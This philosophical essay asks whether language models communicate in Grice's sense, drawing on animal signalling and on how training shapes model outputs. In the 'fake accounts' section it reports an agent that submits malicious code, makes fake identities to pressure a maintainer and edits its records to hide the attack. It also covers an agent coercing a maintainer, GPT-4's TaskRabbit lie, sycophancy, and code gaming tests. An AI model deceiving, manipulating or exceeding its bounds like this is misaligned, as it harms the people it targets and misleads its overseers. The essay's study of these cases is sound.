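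The most obvious objection is that language models do well on tests of theory of mind. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could work out that someone would look for a file in the folder where she had left it, even though a colleague had secretly moved it to another. In a study of long chains such as "I know that you believe that I want...", GPT-4 got 93% of the hardest questions right, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that a model could get such answers from the words alone. Children have to infer mental states from behaviour because they can't observe them directly. But the words "belief" and "pain" appear in the training text, so a model can learn which other words go with them without inferring any hidden cause.

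To support this explanation, Tiehen argues that a theory of mind is so useful that a system that had one should use it all the time to get what it wants, by pleading, bargaining, threatening and lying. He finds little of this behavior in language models. In a famous anecdote from 2023, GPT-4 told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But Tiehen agrees with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that GPT-4 did less on its own than popular accounts suggested. If language models regularly appeared to lie to people to achieve their goals, or threatened to blackmail them, he would consider that far more compelling evidence of a theory of mind than any test score.

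### The Whole Hog thesis and Frankish's puzzle

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what the systems do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from how the systems compute or from a theory of mind. They then rely on links between mental capacities, holding that something that answers a question knows the answer, something that knows also believes, and something that acts has intentions.

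Some critics argue that language models lack things that minds need, such as a body or a connection between words and the world. Cappelen and Dever reply that the models have these things or that minds do not need them, often by comparison with the variety of human abilities. They also argue that invented facts and failures of reasoning do not rule out agency, since people make similar mistakes. They set consciousness aside.

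The argument starts from the claim that ChatGPT answers questions, which a sceptic about speech acts will not grant in the full sense, because answering a question is itself a speech act. Cappelen and Dever argue that this description is not loose talk, and most people do use it without hesitation. But common use does not show that the description is literal, since people also say that a search "found" something. Even if the argument works, it shows only that a chatbot has intentions, not that it intends its readers to recognise any of them.

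The philosopher Keith Frankish has raised a puzzle about why a chatbot would intend to communicate anything. People usually have a reason to communicate. The attendant may intend to inform the visitor out of a desire to be helpful, keep the job or get home on time. A chatbot appears to have no life outside the conversation that could give it such desires. In *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024), Frankish suggests that chatbots are playing a "chat game", in which the only aim is to make good conversational moves. On this view, a chatbot prints "The museum closes at six today" because it is a good move, and the explanation doesn't involve what the visitor will believe. The puzzle is less pressing for an agent with a task, since it may need other people to believe or do things to finish the task.

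### Plans and intentions inside the model

Behaviour alone may not settle whether a model aims at anything before it produces text, but researchers can now look for such aims in its internal activity. In an early study, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and isolated a pattern of activity that represented the task. When they inserted this pattern while a model was processing unrelated text, the model tended to carry out the task there too. The pattern is something like a stored instruction and does not involve an audience.

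Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a clearer case of planning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Internal features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is good evidence that a model can plan a word in advance and write towards it, even though it outputs one token at a time. But to intend someone to believe something, a model would need a plan about that person, not just about a word.

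Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models represent what a user wants. He wrote 120 messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The messages come in pairs that end with the same words, but in one the opening remark shows that the person wants recognition for the achievement, and in the other that they want criticism. Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish the two intentions just before the model replied. On phrasings that were not in its training data, the probe was 100% accurate in all six models, while a classifier given only the words did no better than chance.

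Even when the message didn't state what the person wanted, and said only that the object was a birthday present for the person's mother or was going into a portfolio, the probe identified the likely intention 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the words alone. This counts against Tiehen's suggestion that models rely on observable mental terms, because no word in these messages named the preference. It does not refute the suggestion, since a model could also have learned which replies usually follow mentions of birthdays and portfolios.

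Three of the six models often failed to act on information that the probe could detect. They respected a wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Kwon raised this to between 85% and 98% by adding a related pattern to their internal activity, which suggests that the models had the information but were not using it. All six models are fairly small, and the main contrast is between only two intentions. More importantly, the experiment is about uptake, the hearer's half of communication. It shows that models register what a user is doing in sending a message, but not that they intend anything by their replies.

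### The fake accounts

Tiehen asked for evidence of lying in pursuit of a goal, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a serious candidate. It had given several models a difficult cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

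These messages fit parts of Grice's analysis well. Each one could help only if the maintainer took it as a sincere attempt to persuade, much as a lie works only if the hearer thinks the speaker is trying to inform them. The number of accounts worked more like the planted handkerchief, since it was meant to look like independent support and would have failed if the maintainer had seen through it. We can also ask, as Bennett did about animals, whether the agent wanted to change the maintainer's mind or only to get the code approved. The edits are some evidence that it wanted to change the maintainer's mind, because they did nothing to the code and make sense mainly as an attempt to change what people thought of it.

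It is less clear whom the agent thought it was addressing. In its written reasoning, it called its targets "personas" and often treated them as simulated parts of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a closed simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with sixteen additions. When the researchers added a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

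A mistaken belief that the audience is simulated would not rule out a communicative intention. A trainee negotiating with an actor in a hostage exercise still wants the actor to understand and respond. The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is a bigger problem, because it is hard to say what the model believed about its audience when its answers suggest one belief and its actions another. The same results bear on Stone and Stojnić's point about commitment. A system that continues with a plan as the reasons against it accumulate looks much like Bratman's planner, who has stopped reconsidering. It may also be continuing a pattern, since each replay began from a summary of work in which the attack was already under way.

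The incident occurred under unusual conditions, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But this was not the only such case. Anthropic also describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib, who had rejected its code, to coerce him into changing his mind. Tiehen can still say that such agents reproduce the way manipulative people write, without any grasp of other minds. He can no longer support this by saying that models do not use language to manipulate people for their own ends, which was half of his reply to the test results.

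### Grice's clauses and the museum sentence

An agent with a goal that depends on someone's approval is a much better candidate for communicative intentions than a chatbot that prints "The museum closes at six today" for a visitor. Grice's first clause requires the chatbot to intend the visitor to believe this sentence. Some evidence suggests that models can have such intentions. They can settle on an outcome before they produce any text, they represent what their users want, and some have produced text that is hard to explain except as an attempt to influence somebody. But when a random draw decides whether the visitor reads "six" or "five", it is hard to see how the chatbot could have intended the visitor to believe one of them in particular. This objection no longer holds when the software has just fetched the timetable and "six" is almost certain. Even then, the chatbot may only be making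 the expected move, as Frankish suggests.

The second clause requires the chatbot to intend the visitor to recognise that first intention. The evidence that chatbots meet this requirement is indirect. Models can answer questions about what one person thinks another person wants, and the fake accounts depended on messages that the maintainer would take as attempts to persuade. Neither fact shows that a chatbot giving a closing time represents its own intention as something for the visitor to notice. The evidence that chatbots do not meet the requirement is also indirect. It consists of Tiehen's argument, which has disputed premises, and the fact that training does not specifically reward this kind of recognition.

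Nobody seems to have tested the third clause, which requires the speaker to intend that the visitor's recognition of the intention to inform be part of the reason for the belief. An experiment could use Grice's contrast between the drawing and the photograph. Suppose a chatbot can either state the closing time or display the museum's own timetable, and is told that the visitor regards everything it writes as random text. A speaker who relies on being recognised as trying to inform would show the timetable, because the visitor would have no reason to believe a statement. But a chatbot might also make this choice because people in its training text do so. Researchers would therefore have to find where the model represents the visitor's trust, alter that representation and check whether the choice changes.

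## Animal signals and simpler forms of communicative intention

Animals inform each other about food, danger and mates, but most researchers doubt that they do so by having intentions about each other's intentions. In 1986, Grice wrote that communicative intentions were "plainly too sophisticated" for a creature without language. Some communication may need no intentions, or only simpler ones than Grice required. In either case, a chatbot that fails his test might still communicate.

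### Cues and signals

A wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy to catch, but deer do not limp to inform wolves. Biologists call the limp a cue, a feature that others can use as a guide although it does not exist for that purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts it with a signal, such as the scratches that a tiger leaves high on a tree trunk, which let other tigers know that a big animal holds the territory.

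In an influential 2003 definition, the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper described a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because it does this, and works because the receivers' response has evolved too. Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, explains that this excludes a push, which alters behaviour by force. It also excludes a stag's size, which helps rivals judge how well the stag can fight but did not evolve to inform them. A stag's roar is a signal because, on the standard interpretation, it evolved to make rivals retreat.

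Signals can be false, unlike Grice's natural meaning. The bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog signals to snakes and birds that the frog is toxic. Green and Michel imagine a mutant that has the colours but not the poison, and they think its colours still mean that it is toxic. So a signal can misinform an audience even though nobody intends anything by it.

The mutant's colours can be wrong because they have a selected function. A thing's selected function is the effect that led natural selection, training or design to keep it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Millikan calls a selected function a "proper function" and identifies it with the effect that historically accounts for a thing's existence and reproduction.

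Maynard Smith and Harper's definition covers only signals that evolved biologically, so it leaves out English sentences and improvised gestures. Millikan and Mitchell Green avoid this by also counting learning, culture and deliberate design as ways a signal can get its function.

### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1969 how a signal could get a meaning from its use alone. He described a game in which a state of the world occurs at random. A sender sees the state and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both players gain if the act suits the state.

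Suppose a museum tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to close at five or six. A porter sees the result and lights either a red lamp or a green one. A courier, who has to arrive exactly at closing time, sees only the lamp. Green is no better suited to six than to five, so the porter and courier do equally well with either code, as long as they both use the same one.

In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. Before the porter lights a lamp, each closing time has a probability of 50%. If green means six and the porter never makes a mistake, a green lamp raises the probability of closing at six to 100%. The probability doubles, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the lamp carries 1 bit of information.

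If the porter lights the right lamp only 90% of the time, green raises the probability of six to 90% and lowers that of five to 10%. The average information is then:

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

One mistake in ten therefore removes almost half the information. But a porter who lights the *wrong* lamp 90% of the time also provides 0.53 bits, because the courier could learn to read the lamps the other way round. So the amount of information in a signal does not determine whether communication has succeeded. For Skyrms, communication succeeds perfectly if the receiver acts just as he would after seeing the state himself.

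The players do not have to understand the game to learn to signal. Skyrms describes a sender with an urn for each of two states and a receiver with an urn for each of two signals. The balls in the sender's urns stand for signals, and those in the receiver's urns stand for acts. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. When the act suits the state, each adds another ball of the same colour to the urn just used. In the simplest game, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, mathematicians have proved that this process leads to a perfect signalling system with probability one.

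Skyrms concludes that all meaning is natural meaning, and that conventions are just one of the things that evolution and learning produce. The model supports only a weaker claim, that signals can come to guide action without anyone intending them to. People who tell each other things may still be doing something more. As Skyrms points out, the game also fits speakers with rich mental lives, since the "state" the sender observes could be what the sender wants to communicate.

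### Monkeys, chimpanzees and snakes

In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported that vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024), vervets that hear a leopard call tend to run up trees. They look up and then run into bushes when they hear an eagle call, and stand on two legs and look down when they hear a snake call. To test whether the vervets were simply reacting to the predators, the researchers played recorded calls to wild vervets when no predator was there, as Owren and colleagues (2010) describe in *Redefining animal signaling*. The calls alone produced the appropriate escapes. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) call this kind of communication "functionally semantic".

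The playbacks are good evidence about listeners but not about callers, since a loudspeaker made the calls. A vervet might call as involuntarily as a person screams. Some neurological evidence suggests that monkeys and apes lack the system that gives humans voluntary control of the voice. Later work also found that only the males' calls fit the three-way pattern well. Evolution may favour calls that are often wrong, because a false alarm only makes the listeners run a short way, while a missed eagle can kill one of them.

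In experiments with chimpanzees, researchers let a lone chimpanzee discover a model snake and then watched what it did when others arrived. *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* reports that chimpanzees were more likely to call if the newcomers did not know about the danger, and if the newcomers were socially important to the caller. This suggests that the calls are not just outbursts of fear, since the snake is equally frightening whoever arrives.

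*Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, a 2013 study, tested whether alarm calls meet the standards researchers use for ape gestures. Seven wild chimpanzees each had three trials, one alone and two in company. The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzees called more with an audience, whether they checked the audience and looked back and forth, and whether they kept calling until everyone was safe. Two of the three types of alarm call met the standards. Chimpanzees gave them when friends arrived and stopped only when the others were out of danger. But the sample was small, and only four of the seven solitary trials could be used for comparison because other chimpanzees called or approached during the other three.

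Sooty mangabeys, which are monkeys, did not adjust their calls to what newcomers knew or to who the newcomers were. This could reflect a real difference between monkeys and apes, or it could be an effect of age, because most of the mangabeys tested were juveniles.

Studies of gestures add two further criteria: whether the animal pauses for a response, and whether it elaborates, which means trying something different when a gesture fails. Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne tested elaboration in 2007 with six captive orangutans, which gestured to a person for food they liked. Sometimes the person pretended to understand only partly and handed over half of the food. At other times the person pretended to misunderstand completely and handed over a food they did not like. The orangutans tended to repeat their gestures when they had been partly understood and to switch to new ones when they had been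 completely misunderstood. An animal that gestured only out of excitement would have no reason to respond differently in the two cases.

### How much intention is enough?

These criteria test whether an animal signals in order to get a response. Grice's second clause also requires the animal to intend its audience to recognise that intention. In 2017, Simon Townsend and colleagues proposed dropping this requirement from the definition of intentional communication. On their approach, an animal communicates intentionally if it has a goal, voluntarily directs a signal at a recipient to achieve that goal, and thereby changes the recipient's behaviour in a way that furthers it. Researchers can test each part without establishing what the animal believes about other minds. The approach makes animal studies easier to compare, but it does not determine whether animals meet Grice's second clause.

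Richard Moore instead argues that some animals may satisfy Grice's analysis, because its clauses are less demanding than they look. The usual objection is that a Gricean speaker needs a four-layered thought, "I intend you to believe that I intend you to believe something", and even twelve-year-olds struggle with thoughts that complex. Moore replies that a speaker can meet the second clause by openly addressing someone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a dinner guest who quietly leaves an empty glass where the host may see it is hoping for a refill but has not asked for one. A guest who catches the host's eye and draws attention to the glass makes the intention open. Great apes also make eye contact before they gesture. Moore thinks this can be enough to meet the second clause, and that the ban on deceptive further intentions requires no extra thinking from the animal,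 much as Bennett argued about toddlers.

Moore's critics object that his version is no longer Grice's. He replies that it satisfies Grice's clauses, and that nothing else should matter. The dispute is partly about words, but it also affects how much a speaker must understand about minds to mean something. If eye contact is enough to make an intention open, the speaker needs very little such understanding. But if the speaker must also want the audience to recognise the intention, eye contact may be only a good way to get attention.

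Thom Scott-Phillips sees a sharp break between human and animal communication. He agrees with Moore that meaning requires an open intention, but disagrees about what counts as evidence for one. On his view, an ape that checks its audience and keeps gesturing shows that it wants a response, but not that it wants the other ape to recognise this. In 2023 he and Christophe Heintz placed great apes just short of Gricean communication because, they argued, apes do not aim to reveal an intention to inform. Most ape gestures are requests, which fits this view. The snake calls are harder to reconcile with it because they seem to benefit the listener, but a chimpanzee could want its friends to avoid a snake without wanting them to recognise that wish.

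Other philosophers look for something between a reflex and a Gricean intention. Dorit Bar-On starts from behaviour that expresses a state of mind. When a chimpanzee leaps away from a viper, others can see what it is reacting to and that it is afraid, without needing a theory of its intentions. Animals can bring some of this behaviour under voluntary control. Josh Armstrong, in *Communication before communicative intentions*, argues that vervets communicate with each other as creatures with minds, although they neither have nor recognise communicative intentions. On his account, their calls help callers and listeners represent the same thing, such as a nearby leopard. This requires both to have some voluntary control over what they do, which critics of the vervet research dispute.

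The most general proposal comes from *Organic meaning* (Green, 2019), which defines organic meaning as a designed transfer of information from a sender to a receiver, where the designer may be natural selection, a learning process or a person. Both an eagle alarm call and the sentence "There's an eagle" have organic meaning. Unlike Millikan's similar account, Green's doesn't require the sender and receiver to have a common interest. Green's account therefore fits more easily with *Photuris* fireflies, which imitate the mating flashes of female *Photinus* fireflies and eat the males that respond.

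Because organic meaning covers so much, it explains less about any particular case. Palazzolo thinks that it shows what human and animal communication have in common, but that it does little to explain how language evolved, since it ignores the psychology behind a signal. Mateusz Włodarczyk, whose objections Witek (2021) summarises in *The Origins of Meaning and the Nature of Speech Acts*, argues that Green's examples are only special cases of natural meaning. He also points out that most of them involve just two parties, as when a frog's colours signal something about the frog itself. Human communication typically directs someone's attention to a third thing, such as the museum in "The museum closes at six today."

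### Verbal signalling, repair and persistence in machines

Green and Michel apply the idea of a signal to machines that produce language. If a system is designed to convey the information that its sentences encode, it "verbally signals" that information whenever it produces an indicative sentence. One of their examples is a system that identifies speeding drivers from traffic cameras and automatically writes to them. Its letter signals that the driver owes 50 euros, but the system has no goal for what the driver will believe.

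A museum's chatbot plausibly meets this condition if the museum has set it up to tell visitors the opening hours. If it prints "The museum closes at six today" when the museum closes at five, it misinforms them in much the same way as the mutant frog. Likewise, "I will remind you tomorrow" signals that a reminder will come, which is false if the application has no scheduling tool. But this signal is not yet a promise to send a reminder. It is also unclear whether every chatbot meets the condition. A base model does not seem to, because its developers trained it to continue novels as readily as timetables. The next section considers whether post-training changes this. Green remains neutral in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* on whether language models perform speech acts.

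Verbal signalling does not require the system to want anything. The criteria for ape gestures are stricter, and chatbots and agents do not meet them equally well.

| Criterion | Ape | Chatbot answering a visitor | Agent that can send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the audience | Looks to see whether anyone is watching | Normally runs only when the visitor has written something | Can find out whom to write to |
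| Waiting | Pauses after a gesture | Stops because the software ends its turn | Can look for an answer before it does anything else |
| Persistence | Gestures again if nothing happens | Usually cannot write again until the visitor does | Can send a reminder |
| Elaboration | Tries a different gesture | Can reword an answer that the visitor did not understand | Can reword the message or contact someone else |

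The chatbot does best at repairing misunderstandings. If a visitor asks "When do you close?", reads "six", and replies that they meant the café, the chatbot can give the café's closing time. But it depends on the visitor to point out the misunderstanding, whereas the orangutans could see that they had been given the wrong food. The application also does much of what Moore expects a communicator to do. It displays every reply in the visitor's own window, so the reply is openly addressed to the visitor regardless of what the model represents.

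An agent has to do more of this for itself. The agent in the AISI incident targeted a particular maintainer and changed tactics after a challenge. In an ape, this behaviour would meet the criteria for directing a signal and for elaboration. On Townsend's approach it would be strong evidence of intentional communication, although the messages did not achieve their goal because the maintainer refused.

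### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

The ape criteria are useful because they rule out simpler explanations. Unlike an orangutan that changes its gestures after a misunderstanding, a language model has learned from millions of conversations in which people, presumably with communicative intentions, rephrase what they said. It could therefore rephrase because it wants the user to understand, or because people usually rephrase at that point. The same behaviour is weaker evidence of communicative intent in a model than in an ape, so evidence about what happens inside the model matters more.

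The same difficulty affects Bar-On's approach. A chimpanzee's leap helps others see its fear because fear normally causes such leaps. Green distinguishes expressing a state of mind from merely being expressive of one. A sneer, for example, can be expressive of contempt even when the person feels none. A chatbot's "I'm so sorry to hear that" is expressive of sympathy in this sense, but the model learned the phrase from people who used it, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that the model feels sympathy.

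Moore's argument also gives less support to communicative intent in language models than in apes. Apes have reasons to communicate, such as warning friends about a snake or getting food, and Moore lowered the demands on understanding other minds because apes appear to have limited abilities of that kind. Language models do well on tests of theory of mind, but a chatbot has no obvious reason to communicate, which is the puzzle Frankish raised.

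Needs like these also help explain why animal signals are reliable. Receivers that are harmed too often by false signals tend to stop responding, which can make the signalling system collapse. Where both sides benefit from accurate signals, the sender has little reason to deceive. When a museum's chatbot gives the wrong closing time, the visitor may miss the exhibition and the museum may lose a customer, but the chatbot has no bodily needs that the error could affect. If its sentences have the function of informing people, that function must come from the interests of the people who train, deploy and use it.

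## Whether post-training turns text prediction into communication

Pre-training, the first round of training, only teaches a model to predict text. So if a chatbot's sentences have the function of informing people, that function most likely comes from post-training. Whether post-training supplies it depends on what each kind of post-training rewards.

### What prediction rewards

In pre-training, a program gives the model a piece of text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. For a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the model's loss, or penalty, is

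loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token in light of the tokens before it. A token that the model was sure of adds nothing to the loss, and one that it treated as unlikely adds a lot. The program adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss slightly, and repeats this for an enormous amount of text.

Suppose the museum used to close at five and now closes at six, and four out of five web pages in the training text still give the old time. A model that gives "five" a probability of 80% and "six" 20% has an average loss of 0.50 at that point, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "six" 99% and "five" 1% has an average loss of 3.69. Training on prediction therefore rewards the model for matching the pages, including the ones that are out of date.

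Training a model to predict text does not teach it to favour honest speakers either. The most likely continuation of a swindler's speech in a novel is often a lie. True beliefs about the world help a predictor only where the text's writers were mostly right. They often were, so base models produce much correct information, but a base model that prints "five" has not failed at predicting text.

### What preference training rewards

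A common kind of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing replies. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and then look for a new version of the language model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange text that happens to score well.

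The exact solution to this objective is to multiply the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose β is 1, the true answer, "six", starts at 20% and has a reward of 2, and "five" starts at 80% and has a reward of 0. Since e² is about 7.39, "six" gets 0.2 × 7.39, or about 1.48, and "five" stays at 0.8. After rescaling, the probability of "six" is about 65%.

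The best model still gives the wrong answer about a third of the time because the penalty for changing it further would outweigh the added reward. A model that always printed "six" would receive the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. That is slightly less than the 0.40 scored by the starting model, which has no penalty because it hasn't changed. The 65% model scores 0.82.

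The same arithmetic can make a true answer less likely. Visitors might ask, "You close at five, don't you?", and raters who have not looked up the answer might prefer replies that agree. If "five" then earns the reward of 2, the probability of "six" drops from 20% to about 3%.

| Reward for "six" (true) | Reward for "five" (false) | Penalty weight β | Probability of "six" after training |
|---|---|---|---|
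| 0 | 0 | Any | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 93% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3% |

Real training only approximates these results. But the formula has no term for truth, so truth influences this kind of training only through its effect on the reward.

### Descriptive functions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions. Roughly, an output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to describe how things are, so a false output is a failure. They argue that base models do not meet this requirement, but that models fine-tuned for correctness, or for groundedness (having the support of sources), may. They also require openness to sanction, which they think these fine-tuned models lack.

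On this view, a base model's outputs may have no function beyond being statistically probable. Williams and Bayne add a reason to think chatbot outputs have a further function. Many of the ways people use chatbots depend on the outputs being informative often enough, so their informativeness helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This fits several accounts of assertion, which hold that it aims at truth or functions to give hearers true beliefs.

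In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a related conclusion by asking whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world and not just about words. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate function that this prediction serves. Preference training can supply an ultimate function because developers typically instruct raters to rank truthful replies above false ones, so success depends on how the world is. An internal state that carries information about museums, and helps the model answer truthfully about them, survives this training because it carries that information.

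A model's internal states can represent things in the world even though its information comes only from text that people wrote. Most people have never come across enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. The model doesn't have to be accurate either. Vervets and other prey animals often raise false alarms, but their internal states still represent predators.

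Coelho Mollo and Millière do not conclude that language models understand language or perform linguistic acts. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that fine-tuning can make truth part of the standard of correctness for a model's internal states, which can then count as beliefs. Having beliefs would bring a model closer to being a speaker, but it could have them without communicating anything to anyone.

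The boundary between base models and chatbots is also less sharp than it first appears. A base model that has learned to predict legal moves in a board game may track the position on the board, because doing so is an efficient way to predict them. A prompt can also temporarily set a standard of truth. If a museum gives a base model ten visitors' questions with correct answers, then an eleventh question, a false answer to the eleventh fails by the standard of the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer these cases more tentatively than they offer the argument from preference training.

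Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later summary of their argument, asks how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller. Engineers tune the controller until it guides a machine well, and in both cases people judge the success. The comparison is compatible with the view that a chatbot's outputs have descriptive functions, since a controller's readings can have a function too. But an output can have such a function without anyone meaning anything by it, as a tree frog's colours do.

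### Truth, approval or success at the task

Raters told to reward truth may still reward something else. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants across various writing tasks, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). They also found that human preference data tended to favour replies that matched users' views over accurate ones. As Stone and Stojnić describe the results, many chatbots praised work more highly when the user was invested in it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user challenged them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that training against learned preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement, and that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

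The assistants in Sharma's study are now old, but they show what the training objective can select for. If a chatbot's selected function is to win approval, it performs that function when it prints "five" for a visitor who hopes for that answer. The comparison with prey animals does not help here, because an animal's false alarm is a side effect of having a system that detects predators, whereas a flattering falsehood may be exactly what was rewarded.

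Still, seeking approval does not always conflict with telling the truth. Children learn to talk partly through other people's approval, yet their words describe things. A parent who praises a child for saying "dog" usually does so because there is a dog. Whether the two conflict depends on what the approval is based on, which for a chatbot probably varies with the question. Raters can easily check simple arithmetic, but they can't easily check whether an essay is good or when a museum in another city closes.

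The reward model also reduces many different reactions to one score. *Semantic Reward Collapse* suggests that dissatisfaction with a wrong answer and dissatisfaction with an awkward one can get mixed together in the training signal. In that case, the internal states that survive training might track the time a rater would accept, and so may not be straightforwardly about closing times. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's states may follow features that matter for reward or control but do not match human concepts.

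*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes preference training as rewarding politeness to people and indifference to truth. In its example, a model without access to a calendar prints "The meeting is at 3 PM". The paper treats this output as an assertion and a claim to knowledge, which assumes that the model can assert. The criticism of the reward does not depend on this assumption and may even weaken the case for it, because an output whose only function is to please has no descriptive function.

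Developers can avoid flattery by training on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests, because the program does not reward agreement. This training supports a descriptive function better than ratings do, but it selects for passing the check, which is not quite the same as truth. Code can pass a test by exploiting a gap in it, and a check on the final answer does not reward true explanations along the way.

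Checks can also reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing, so it gets the best score by always guessing. If a wrong answer lost 1 point instead, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would be the better reply. A person who asserts something presents it as more than a guess. The first scoring rule rewards correct answers, but it also trains the model to present guesses the same way it presents claims it has good grounds for.

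Training cannot check a chatbot's answer about a closing time that the museum has not yet set, but it can reward a general practice, such as finding the current timetable and repeating what it lists. The chatbot's function would then be to report its source faithfully. If the timetable had a misprint, the chatbot would still have performed that function, like an attendant who reads out the wrong time from a faulty schedule.

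### Training history or present use

All of these arguments derive a chatbot's function from its history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, instead derives it from what people want the system to do. On its definition, an AI system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A museum that deploys a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours thereby gives it that function, even if the model was trained only to predict text.

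The abstract is mainly about what a model's internal states represent, so it also has to explain how those states get functions when nobody designs them one by one and engineers often do not know what they do. It compares them to some of the minerals in ancient Roman concrete, which help the concrete resist seawater by forming tiny plates that stop cracks. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. Because the plates help it last, forming them is, on this view, a function of the minerals. Likewise, a state inside a network has the function of carrying information about closing times if that is how it helps the chatbot answer visitors.

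A model can fail at its deployment function, just as it can fail at a function it got from training. Deployment functions also suit the aims of researchers who look inside a model, since they usually want to explain how it succeeds or fails at the work people now give it. Suppose training has made the museum's chatbot flatter people, and it prints "five" to please a visitor. This might be a success judged by the chatbot's training history, but it is a mistake judged by its deployment function, and both the visitor and the museum would call it one.

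But people can use the same model for incompatible purposes. The museum may want to inform visitors, while a swindler uses the model to write convincing lies about a fake museum. The definition appears to give the model both functions, so we need to know whose purpose counts on each occasion. Training history also helps explain why the model tends to produce the text it does. People's purposes cannot explain this, because a museum's wish for a reliable chatbot does not make the chatbot reliable.

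If a language model's output "The museum closes at six today" gets its function from the museum's purposes, then the museum has at least as good a claim as the model to be the one informing the visitor. An electronic sign gets its descriptive function in the same way, and few people think that the sign asserts anything.

### One speaker or many characters

Having the function of informing people does not by itself give a chatbot a point of view from which to inform them. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in 2022 that a base model is best understood as a simulator, which can produce many characters, such as an attendant, a swindler or a ghost, without being any of them. On this view, its text may contain assertions only in the way a novel does, as statements made by characters.

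Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots in a 2023 paper on role play. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A person who did this would be cheating, but the chatbot may never have chosen an object. Models can plan ahead in some tasks, however, as they did with the rhyming couplets.

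Post-training makes one character, a helpful assistant, much more likely than the others a model could produce. This affects more than tone, because a stable assistant gives users a default voice and so helps them recognise a story or a quotation as something different. Williams and Bayne note that chatbots ask questions, give warnings, quote and pretend, and that people worry less about falsehoods in a story they have asked for than in an answer to a factual question.

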